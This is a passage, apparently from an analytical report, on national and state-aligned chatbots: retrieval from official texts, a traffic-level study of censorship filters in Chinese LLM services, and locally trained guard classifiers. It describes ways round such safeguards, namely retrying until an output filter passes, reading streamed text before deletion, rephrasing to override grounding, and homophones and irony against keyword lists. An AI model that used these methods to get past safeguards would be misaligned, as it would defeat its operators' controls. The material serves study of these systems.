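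Later researchers replaced the fixed α with one that changes from token to token. *CoCoA* (2025) sets the weight from signs of conflict between the two sets of probabilities, and *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether a sentence conflicts with the model's knowledge. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), Jiang, Wu and colleagues questioned whether the document should get extra weight at all. They found that on ordinary questions with a correct passage, context-aware decoding at α = 1 cut Llama 3 8B's score from 31.6% to 14.8%. Part of the damage was to answer length, as Llama kept writing past the answer and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 stopped early, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming".

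At every token, the new method checks whether the passage raises or lowers the model's confidence in its top choice. If confidence rises, the method pushes the output further towards the passage, and if it falls, the method pulls the output back towards what the model learned in training. When the passage was wrong but the model had learned the right answer, ordinary generation kept the right answer 1% to 5% of the time across four models, compared with less than 1% for context-aware decoding and 16% to 33% for the new method.

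Those figures suggest that the problem of 2023 has largely reversed, since models now follow a bad passage almost every time without any help. The improvement is also of little use to a state that wants the model to follow its paper, because it lets the model depart from the paper. All of these methods need the model's raw scores or probabilities, which an operator can't get from a hosted service that returns only text. Britain and Estonia rely on such services, so they can only use instructions.

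### Systems that answer from official and religious texts

Of the government chatbots described here, GOV.UK Chat has the clearest published error figures. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service reports two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of questions within scope get an accurate answer. The inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an outside group, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, tested the chatbot and found it helpful for pointing people to the right page, but thought its accuracy might still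 be limited.

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of Qatar's national Fanar platform that answers questions about Islam. A classifier sorts each question into one of nine types, and it classified 90.1% of 700 test questions correctly. Requests for a Quran verse go to a database that returns the exact text, because a paraphrase of scripture would be an error. For questions about religious law, the system retrieves sources and cites them in its answers. For zakat (obligatory alms) and inheritance, the model only extracts the amounts and the heirs, and an ordinary program does the calculations.

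Abbas and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against reference answers. The system scored 65.4% on one set of open questions about Islam, compared with 48.2% for the Fanar model alone and 56.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the commercial models they tried. On questions in the style of a fatwa (a scholar's legal opinion), it scored 65.1%, compared with 44.5% for Fanar alone and 67.0% for Gemini. The added components raised Fanar's scores by 17 to 21 points, but about a third of the answers were still wrong or missing. The scores don't measure how often a citation supports the sentence beside it.

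The doctrine is built into the calculators as well as the documents. The calculators follow Sunni rules, so a Shia family gets a Sunni division of the estate. Where the Sunni schools of law disagree, the program returns both results, for example the Hanafi school's and the majority's. Another state could have asked for only its official school's answer.

The most openly ideological case, and the least documented, is a closed chatbot based largely on Xi Jinping Thought, the Chinese president's political doctrine. A research institute under China's internet regulator launched it in 2024, as Zhuang reported in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*, and it was then in internal testing. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports seven databases, six of them mostly about information technology. Tom's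 Hardware's *New Chinese chatbot was trained on President Xi Jinping's philosophies on socialism* adds that the base model was a Chinese open-source one. Both outlets describe the databases as training material, which would make this a weight-level change. But several have "knowledge base" in their names, a common term for a collection used in retrieval, so it is plausible, but only an inference, that the chatbot retrieves from them. No accuracy figures seem to be public.

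### What retrieval can't guarantee

*Ansari* (2026), which describes an Islamic assistant that has handled 140,000 conversations, treats the collection as the boundary of what the system may assert. That boundary holds only as long as the model follows the instruction to stay inside it. If the student asks about an expulsion from the valley that no approved document mentions, the chatbot can decline, give a partial answer, or answer from its weights, which may reproduce the base model's account. Velmark has to choose one of these in advance for every question its collection doesn't cover.

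Search software also returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant, unless someone sets a cut-off. Irrelevant passages can do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded an answer they had already learned in over 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

A chatbot can leave out a crucial part of an answer even when the collection contains it. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a case in which GOV.UK Chat used an authoritative source but omitted a threshold and did not ask for the details needed to check whether it applied. This can happen when the source text is split between a rule and its exception, though the cause in that case isn't known. A user who sees a correct general rule with an official link has little reason to look further.

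Citations create a related problem. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieval substantially improved correctness, and that letting the model search repeatedly improved it further. But it lists among the problems still to solve "citation laundering", which means using a real source to give authority to a claim it doesn't support. For example, Velmark's chatbot might write that historians agree about the valley and link to a genuine ministry paper that doesn't mention historians. More often, the reference is too incomplete to check. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that AI answers seldom invented religious content outright, but commonly quoted hadiths (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) without the book, chapter or number.

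Operators often use another model to check large numbers of answers, and that model has its own learned knowledge. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to check an answer against a reference. The answer faithfully repeated a passage of absurd dental advice, including motor oil for toothache. Although it matched the reference, GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Most people would welcome that, but such a check could also mark down a chatbot for faithfully repeating Velmark's official history.

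Users can also reduce a chatbot's reliance on the documents. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a request to use its own knowledge cut GPT-5.5's reliance on the document to 6%. That test had no system prompt, so no higher-ranked instruction competed with the request. In a national chatbot, the operator's instruction would normally override such a request, but not every time, and a student who keeps rephrasing it may eventually get the model's own account of the valley. An operator who can't accept that needs separate software to check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the student.

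## Filters on questions, searches and answers

The simplest filter is a keyword filter, which checks a text against a list of forbidden words and phrases. It needs no AI and adds no noticeable delay. Each entry can be one term or a combination of terms, and the filter blocks any text that contains all the terms of at least one entry.

Suppose Velmark lists "Orren" on its own. The filter then stops the student's question about who owns the valley, but also a question about the valley's weather. If Velmark instead lists "Orren" in combination with "Tasnia", the weather question goes through, and so does "who owns the Orren Valley?", while a question about trains from Tasnia to Orren does not. The filter matches characters and not meanings, so any list blocks some harmless questions and misses some that officials care about. (Some operators add a guard classifier as well.)

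Chinese internet companies had used keyword lists for years before they built chatbots, and China's security standard now sets a minimum size for these lists. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach (2011), in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, sent Chinese queries to Baidu, Google, Yahoo and Bing. The filters for pornographic terms sometimes removed innocent terms that contained the same common characters. The search engines also filtered the names of China's top leaders along with those of activists. Both kinds of overblocking also occur in chatbots.

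### Comparing the traffic with the screen

A user who gets a refusal can't see whether a filter or the model produced it. To find out, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded both what the service sent to the browser and what the browser showed, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, but they took the measurements from 9 to 16 March 2025, and the five services they studied have all changed since.

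The team and three experts on Chinese information controls wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed them into the public websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance), Kimi and Qwen at a human pace, with web search on and a new chat for each question. It ran the full set five times, for a total of 6,000 conversations (240 questions × 5 services × 5 runs). As it ran, the team decrypted the traffic between browser and service.

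The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs. The questions were deliberately provocative, so the figures don't measure how often the services block ordinary users' questions.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Where most blocks happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output, 78.6% |
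| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output, 53%; after search, 31.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output, 62.2% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input, 88.7% |

The study counted only blocks by separate software, so an answer in the official framing would have counted as unblocked. A service that blocked little, such as Doubao, did not necessarily answer freely.

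### Four places to block

An input block comes before the service searches the web or generates any text. DeepSeek and Kimi open the connection that normally carries the answer but send a content-filter error through it instead. Qwen rejects the request with an error labeled with the stage, "input". The researchers observed these three filters directly. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such error, so the researchers inferred an input block when a pop-up suggested changing the subject before any answer had begun.

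For every question blocked at this point, Ablove and colleagues found at least one combination of keywords that the filter also blocked on its own. A keyword list would produce this result, but a trained classifier might too. The researchers got past every filter they tested.

Baidu-Chat was the only service that blocked between receiving a question and searching. It announces its search terms, and sometimes the connection then closes without any results. Since Baidu-Chat uses the question itself as its search term, this block works much like an input filter. The researchers recorded only one ordinary input block for the service.

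DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked after the search, when the results had reached the browser but the answer had not started. Kimi's server sends the browser a command to remove the results, then a filter error. The sign is less obvious in Baidu-Chat, where a refusal arrives all at once instead of in small pieces like a real answer. A filter at this point could check the fetched pages as well as the question, so a harmless question might be blocked because of what the search found. The study doesn't establish whether that happened, but later measurements show filters reacting to documents in this way.

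An output block happens after the service has sent some or all of the answer. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi send an error, and the page replaces the text with a refusal. Doubao cuts the answer short and adds a stock sentence about being unable to answer, which looks like part of the reply. Baidu-Chat sends the whole answer, but the page shows only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two.

The Baidu-Chat method can mislead users. In their conference talk, Ablove and colleagues showed an answer about the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976. The page displayed one sentence, which credited the campaign with moving China from traditional to modern culture and from an agricultural to an industrial civilisation. The omitted part described how Mao used the campaign to consolidate his power and became China's absolute ruler. A user would have seen a flattering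 answer and no refusal. The filter in effect steered the narrative, though nothing suggests that Baidu chose the cut for that reason.

Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes leave an answer on the screen and add a warning instead of blocking it. Qwen also attaches topic tags, such as "Politics", "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values", to questions that it lets through. Doubao sends a risk code from 0 to 13 that the user never sees. Every block by Doubao had the code 1, 5, 6 or 13. The meanings of the codes aren't public, but the codes suggest that Doubao sorts messages into more categories than just allowed and forbidden.

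### Language and search results

DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions at the input in both simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Those three and Kimi all blocked two questions in both scripts, one asking what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the other asking what "May 35th" means (a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre). The simplest explanation is that operators write separate rules for each language.

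In English, Qwen's rules blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but in Chinese Qwen usually answered both in full. Perhaps Alibaba saw less need for a block in Chinese because the answers already followed the official line, but the study doesn't test this.

The search results were surprisingly open. Among the ten most common sites for each service, 33 sites in all, the researchers found seven that China's national firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat 23.6, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5.2. Companies with their own platforms favoured them, with 45% of Baidu-Chat's links going to baidu.com and 22% of Doubao's going to Toutiao, ByteDance's news service.

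These services therefore fetched foreign pages and blocked some of the answers afterwards, whereas Velmark's closed collection would rely on approved sources. When search results included Wikipedia, for example, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 replies, Kimi blocked 107 of 264 and Qwen blocked 34 of 373. This doesn't prove that Wikipedia triggered the filters, because questions that lead to a Wikipedia page on Chinese censorship are sensitive anyway.

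Searching was associated with fewer blocks on Baidu-Chat and more on DeepSeek. Baidu-Chat answered 65% of the time after a completed search and 2.2% of the time when it announced a search and then dropped it. DeepSeek answered 22.4% of the time after a search and 88.3% without one. One possible reason is that DeepSeek seldom searched, and did so mostly for topics its filter was likely to catch.

The team worked from the United States. Checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same kinds of blocking, so users abroad get Chinese filters too. None of the tests ran from mainland China, where the search results could differ.

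### Why a second attempt can succeed

An input filter gets the same text each time someone asks the same question. If its rules are fixed, F_in(x) has only one result, so the filter either always blocks the question or never does. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input in all five runs.

An output filter checks the chatbot's answer, and the chatbot generates a new answer each time it is asked a question. The study found 349 cases in which a particular service blocked its own answer to a particular question at least once in five runs. The service blocked its answer in all five runs in only 29 of those cases.

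Ordinary chance can produce a gap this large. Suppose an answer contains flagged content with probability 0.6, and the filter always catches it. The probability of five blocks in a row is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. The probability of at least one block is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. Nearly every question of this kind would therefore appear among the output-blocked ones, but only about one in 13 would look consistently blocked. Even at a probability of 0.9, five blocks in a row would happen only 59% of the time. The real share, 29 of 349, is also about 8%, but that is partly a coincidence. Real questions have many different probabilities, and the web pages behind an answer can change between runs.

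Chatbots blocked their answers most consistently when the question was hard to answer without using sensitive words. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in every language, because a correct answer names Xi Jinping. Baidu-Chat was just as consistent in blocking its answers about the sources of tension between China and the United States, a topic that brings up the South China Sea.

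The models' own refusals were no more reliable. When a model refused a question without triggering a filter, it did so in three out of five runs on average. Qwen's answers also varied. Of its five answers in Simplified Chinese about Qin Gang, the foreign minister whom China removed in 2023, one described a normal rotation of officials and four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. This inconsistency gives companies that are legally required to exclude certain content a good reason to add filters outside the model.

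Velmark would have to choose between consistency and precision. With the output filter, a student whose answer disappears can ask again and may get an answer that passes the filter. Putting "Orren" on the input list would block every question containing the word, including questions for geography homework.

### Checking an answer while it appears

Chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model generates it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer. An 800-token answer at 50 tokens a second takes 16 seconds to generate, and a service that checked the whole answer before showing any of it would make the user wait at least that long. If the service shows the text first and checks it afterwards, the user sees some of what the filter later removes.

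DeepSeek told the German broadcaster DW that Taiwan in practice operates as an independent state, and seconds later replaced the answer with a suggestion to talk about something else. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests from around July 2025 in which testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. It named several scientists and began to name the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo, but when "Liu…" appeared, the entire text vanished. Deleting text in front of the user is a poor way to hide it, because the user can see which name the operator objects to.

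The traffic contained more than the user had time to read before a block. Ablove and colleagues found that blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so almost the whole text had already reached the user's machine. Kimi stopped sending text earlier, and Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer. When a block came after the search, the user's machine had also received all the search links. In their talk, the researchers warned that these leaks may not last. An operator could close them by holding the text on its own server until the check is complete.

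Holding the text need not cost much time if the filter checks one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a filter of this kind, gives formulas for the delay. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, v the model's speed in tokens per second, M the number of sentences and c the time for one check. The total time is

- N/v + c, if the service checks the finished answer once
- N/v + M·c, if the model waits for each sentence to pass before it goes on
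- N/v + (M − 1)·max(0, c − N/(M·v)) + c, if the model writes the next sentence while the filter checks the last one

In the paper's measurements, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and one check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the total time is 3.24 seconds if the service checks the finished answer, 3.78 seconds if the model pauses while each sentence is checked, and 3.24 seconds if sentences are checked in parallel while the model keeps writing. The user waits the full 3.24 seconds for the first words if the service checks the finished answer, but only about a quarter of a second with either sentence-by-sentence method. Parallel checking adds little time because the model needs 200 milliseconds to write a sentence, so each check finishes well before the next sentence is ready. With a model ten times as fast, each sentence takes only 20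 milliseconds, so parallel checks fall behind and the total rises from 0.32 seconds without any check to 0.60 seconds.

A filter that checks an answer sentence by sentence can't take back sentences it has already passed. Suppose Velmark's chatbot writes that the valley has had three governments since 1900, and the next sentence calls the valley disputed. The filter stops the second sentence, but the student has already read the first. Researchers have worked on this problem for harmful content in general, not for political rules. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor, trained on 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels on individual tokens, that runs alongside the model and updates its verdict with every new token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate from an unfinished answer whether the rest is likely to be harmful. Stopping earlier leaks less,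 but it also stops some answers that would have turned out fine.

### Measurements since the spring of 2025

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between network traffic and what appeared on screen. Newer evidence comes mostly from researchers who sent text to the companies' APIs, often for some other purpose, and received errors.

DeepSeek's blocks were consistent over time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots every two weeks from July to September 2025 to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics. It switched between refusing and repeating only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173. The request already contained the sensitive text, so a filter had the same material to check each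 time. Some of DeepSeek's English refusals were polite sentences that could have come from the model, but many were an error reading "Content Exists Risk". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) had recorded the same error in February and March 2025.

An input filter can reject a harmless question because of the documents retrieved to answer it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) used retrieval to ask 20 models about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, on matters such as revenue growth, because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Filters from two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, rejected questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Such refusals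 were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts, but an operator that combines retrieval with a filter may end up blocking its own approved sources.

Leaders' names remained a common trigger for filters. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models search for information, Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked 338 of 10,795 steps by a Qwen3 model, and 97.9% of the blocks were on Chinese history. The filter blocked every step on the articles about the former leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng.

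Whether a user encounters the filter can depend on how they access the model. Moonshot's own interface refused 20 of Spörer's questions to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all 20 when they went through an intermediary company. Questions sent through an intermediary may still be filtered, however. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max refused none of Spörer's financial questions through the intermediary OpenRouter, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports errors on questions about Taiwan sent to the same model, also through OpenRouter. The paper infers that a filter on the server stopped these questions before they reached the model.

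*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) reports the most precise search for a trigger. Potash was running a guessing game in which a model gets up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs at once, and Moonshot's interface for Kimi K3 rejected the largest requests without indicating which paragraph was at fault. Potash repeatedly halved the text and resent it, and after 105 requests had traced the blocks to three of the 1,024 paragraphs. They were about a class of Taiwanese warship, an intellectual whom the Communist Party purged, and a Hong Kong activist. The activist's paragraph also stopped GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now Z.ai). At that rate, five random paragraphs would contain a trigger about 1.5% of the time and a hundred would contain one about 25% of the time, so long documents are much more likely to be blocked.

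Moonshot's filter was also less repeatable than the input filters of March 2025. It blocked one request ten times in a row after letting the identical request through twice. Six of the 20 refusals Spörer got from Moonshot were about Nintendo, and he found nothing politically sensitive in its report. A fixed keyword list would give the same result each time, and someone could usually find the offending word. Moonshot hasn't explained how its filter works, but these results look more like the output of a trained classifier.

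## Classifiers trained on local political and religious categories

Developers in Qatar, Singapore, Taiwan and China have published accounts of guard classifiers they trained for local conditions. Unlike a keyword list, a guard learns from examples, so its behaviour depends heavily on who chose and labelled them.

### How developers build a guard

Developers start with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of message the guard should catch. Velmark's list might include "territorial integrity" and "insults to religion". They then collect or generate examples for each category, along with harmless messages that look similar. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards for 119 languages and dialects, gives the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Without the harmless examples, the guard might learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

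People or other models label each example, and training adjusts the guard's weights until its output matches the labels. Most developers start from an existing language model, so the guard can already process the language. The guard has to check every message, so it is usually much smaller than the chatbot it protects.

The trained guard gives each message x a score s(x), often the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". The operator chooses a threshold τ (tau), and the software blocks the message if

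s(x) ≥ τ

Suppose Velmark's guard scores a student's question about why maps differ at 0.35, an essay explaining Tasnia's claim at 0.55, and a call for an armed uprising in the valley at 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 blocks only the call, 0.5 also blocks the essay, and 0.3 blocks all three. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, and outsiders can't see the change.

The balance of safe and unsafe training examples also affects how strict a guard is. Alibaba's team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its guard pass some borderline messages it had flagged before. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) measured the effect on a guard they built at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom. When half of the training examples were unsafe, the guard wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe messages and caught 96.2% of unsafe ones. When about 7% were unsafe, which is closer to real traffic,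 it wrongly flagged 0.2% and caught 94.0%.

### FanarGuard

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for Arabic and English from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that checks a question together with its answer. In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat. A chatbot might reply that frog is safe and a delicacy. An ordinary safety filter would not stop that answer, even though it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

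To find such topics, the developers looked through the logs of Qatar's Fanar chatbot for answers that users had flagged as out of line with Arab norms. They grouped these and added to them, ending with 27 topics under eight headings:

- family and social norms: marriage and divorce, polygamy
- gender roles: women's education and work, male guardianship, equality, inheritance, oppression of women
- health and the body: abortion, contraception, cosmetic surgery, mercy killing, cloning, stem cells, halal and forbidden foods
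- identity and minorities: Muslim migration to the West, Sharia in non-Muslim countries, apostasy
- law and governance: Islamic criminal law, Islamic statehood, secularism
- politics: relations between faiths, the role of religious leaders
- religious insult: blasphemy laws, freedom of religion and expression, Islamophobia, predestination
- sexuality: homosexuality and LGBTQ+ matters

Language models wrote 22,264 questions on these topics, and other models answered them under one of two system prompts. One prompt asked for respect for Arab and Middle Eastern traditions. The other, meant to produce answers that the guard should mark down, asked for Western liberal values, including personal autonomy, freedom of expression and gender equality. The developers added culturally relevant examples from public safety datasets. They used Google Translate to put everything into Arabic because language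 models often refuse to translate harmful text. Three people rated a sample of the translations at 4.49 out of 5. The worst error turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

Four judge models, two from Alibaba and one each from Google and the Canadian company Cohere, marked the answers from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and for cultural alignment. The harmlessness label is the average of the four marks, but the cultural label is the lowest, so the strictest judge determines it. For cultural alignment, an answer that strongly respects religious and cultural expectations gets 5, and one that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" gets 3. An even-handed answer about apostasy therefore gets a middling mark. Disrespect for Arab culture and Islamic values also counts against an answer's harmlessness, so the two scores are not fully separate.

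After removing some of the many high-scoring examples, the developers had about 468,000 question-and-answer pairs for harmlessness and 434,000 for culture. They trained guards with 0.4, 2.6 and 4.3 billion weights. Training the largest took 71 hours on a single GPU, so a small institute can afford this method.

The cultural test used 1,008 questions, mostly from the flagged logs, with 1,448 answers. Three bilingual annotators with doctorates in the social sciences, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated the answers. A quarter of the answers averaged below 3, including about 20% of those from the Arabic models Fanar and ALLaM and 30% to 37% of those from general-purpose models.

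The annotators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. On average, one annotator's mark differed from the mean of the other two by 0.80 points, and the largest FanarGuard model's mark differed from the mean of all three by 0.79. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the guard agrees with people better than people agree with each other. That is too generous, because an average of three people's marks varies less than an average of two, and the guard's correlation was 0.54, below the annotators' 0.64. The guard did do better than the judge models that had labelled its training data, which averaged an error of 0.91 points and a correlation of 0.38.

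The developers compared FanarGuard with general-purpose guards on ordinary harms such as violence, using five public tests in English and in Arabic translation. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are actually forbidden) with recall (the share of forbidden messages that the guard flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Guard | Weights, billions | English | Arabic |
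|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard, small | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| FanarGuard, medium | 2.6 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| FanarGuard, large | 4.3 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MD-Judge | 7 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The two best English guards did poorly in Arabic, so a state whose citizens write in Arabic has a good reason to train a local guard even if it has no interest in filtering politics or religion. Separate evidence supports the cultural score. Versions of FanarGuard trained on safety data alone did much worse on the cultural test, so a guard doesn't pick up cultural norms from general safety examples.

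### SEA-Guard

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) covers a far more varied region. The team, from AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC, trained guard models in Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The models come in three sizes, two of which are built on versions of Singapore's SEA-LION.

The list has 53 topics. Many are everyday matters such as food, festivals, ghosts and the lottery. Others are political, including government systems, protest, elections, territorial disputes and propaganda.

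Almost all of the data is synthetic. For each item, software picks a country, a topic, a type of request and a target label (safe, sensitive or harmful), favouring combinations that are still rare. One model turns these choices into detailed guidelines, for example for sensitive questions about religious food rules in Singapore. A second model writes the question as six different people might ask it, such as a foreign visitor or a child, in English and in the local language. Four models then write answers. The country matters because customs differ even between neighbours. At the Songkran new year festival, people in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the start and people in Thailand at the end, so correct advice for one country would be wrong for the other.

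To label an item, a model reasons through it ten times and each time picks one of five grades: 0 (safe), 0.25, 0.5 (sensitive), 0.75 or 1 (harmful). The item is labeled safe if the average is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and sensitive if it is in between. Suppose a question about a banned protest gets 0.75 six times and 0.5 four times. The average is 0.65, so the label is "sensitive". If one of the 0.5 grades had been 0.75, the average would have been 0.675 and the label "harmful".

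Software discarded items whose label didn't match the target and items that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily. About 870,000 items per language remained. Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 items each. They rated 79.5% as good, 12.3% as awkwardly written but correctly labelled, and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor items were in Burmese, where the text sometimes slipped into Thai or English.

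The table compares the largest SEA-Guard with three general-purpose guards. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, and 100 is perfect. The cultural questions are in the local languages, and the other columns are averages that include English.

| Guard | Cultural questions, "in the wild" | Cultural questions, "content generation" | Cultural answers | General questions | General answers |
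|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.0 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.0 | 47.6 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 96.0 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 95.6 | 44.1 | 66.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |

SEA-Guard did well on general safety although its training data contained no general safety datasets. Adding some made its cultural results worse.

SEA-Guard's weak column matters most for a national chatbot, because it covers requests to write or explain something about a culturally delicate subject. The largest SEA-Guard wrongly flagged 56.4% of acceptable English questions in this category and 49.3% of those in local languages, compared with about 1% "in the wild". Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 10.3% and 16.4% of the same questions, and its F1 score was about as good or slightly better. SEA-Guard is better at ranking these questions by severity,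 but its built-in cut-off is far too strict for them. Some of the wrongly flagged questions may be ones that people had rated "sensitive", since it isn't clear whether the figure counts those as acceptable.

Tasawong and colleagues reply that the operator decides how to treat the middle group by setting the threshold. They admit that the threshold is less useful because every guard, including theirs, separates this group poorly from its neighbours.

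### A Chinese guard and the three lists

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard classifier from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. Its taxonomy has 31 risk types in five groups, as China's security standard does. The first group, "Violations of Core Socialist Values", includes inciting subversion, inciting separatism and damaging the national image.

The developers collected about 480,000 texts from Quora, X and Weibo by keyword, and used an uncensored model to turn some of them into questions. They also had 46,742 real questions from working Chinese services. They then rewrote the questions with homophones, allusions and irony, which Chinese internet users commonly use to evade keyword lists. During training, a second model kept producing rewrites and learned to write harder ones from those the guard misclassified. This raised the F1 score of the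 largest guard from 78.9 to 89.8 out of 100.

General-purpose guards detect little of the content in the political categories. On incitement to subversion, CHILLGuard scored 90.0, while Llama Guard 3 scored 13.9 and Google's ShieldGemma 9B scored 1.1. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 78.5 in its strict mode and 61.0 in its loose one. A foreign guard placed in front of a Chinese chatbot would therefore let through most of what the rules forbid. However, CHILLGuard's absolute scores are inflated because four Chinese models voted on the labels for both its training and test data. The scores partly measure how well it predicts that vote.

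| | FanarGuard | SEA-Guard | CHILLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | 27 topics on which Arab and Western answers may differ | 53 topics, each with safe, sensitive and harmful examples | 31 types of violation |
| Source of the list | Users' complaints, extended by the developers | The developers | Chinese regulations |
| Religion | Apostasy, blasphemy laws, forbidden foods | Religion, Muslims, food rules | Discrimination by belief |
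| Minorities | LGBTQ+ matters, Muslim migrants | Minority rights, LGBTQ+ matters, discrimination | Ethnic hatred; ethnic and regional discrimination |
| Government | Islamic statehood, secularism | Protest, elections, territorial disputes | Subversion, separatism, national image |
| Labels | Lowest mark of four models | Ten passes by a model | Majority vote of four Chinese models; DeepSeek breaks ties |

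SEA-Guard's list includes topics that are not forbidden in themselves, such as "elections", and its training data includes acceptable questions about elections. CHILLGuard's list includes offences, such as "damaging the national image". All three teams have disclosed their methods, and FanarGuard is available through a public API, but there seems to be no public confirmation that any national chatbot uses one of these classifiers.

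### From protecting a faith to protecting a government

None of FanarGuard's headings covers criticism of a ruler or a ministry, but several of its religious topics are also matters of law. An answer that calls a blasphemy law unjust also criticises any state that enforces it. Under the marking guide, judges give a score of 1 to answers that promote views in conflict with core religious values, and a judge could easily apply that to criticism of the law. The developers were trying to prevent offence to believers and did not test whether the guard distinguishes it from criticism of a law. A government could use the same score to suppress debate about its laws.

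The overlap is more direct in CHILLGuard's taxonomy, which groups ethnic hatred with subversion and separatism but puts ethnic discrimination in a different group. If a user writes that the police mistreat a minority, a labeller could file the message under "undermining national unity" or "damaging the national image", even though it defends the minority. Complaints made on a minority's behalf can then be hidden in a category that appears to protect it.

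*SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, lists "malicious caricature" of political leaders alongside defamation and threats. It also lists "nihilistic" accounts of sensitive historical events, a term that recalls "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's label for accounts of history that contradict its own. Threats against an official would be an offence almost anywhere, but caricature is a normal part of politics in many countries.

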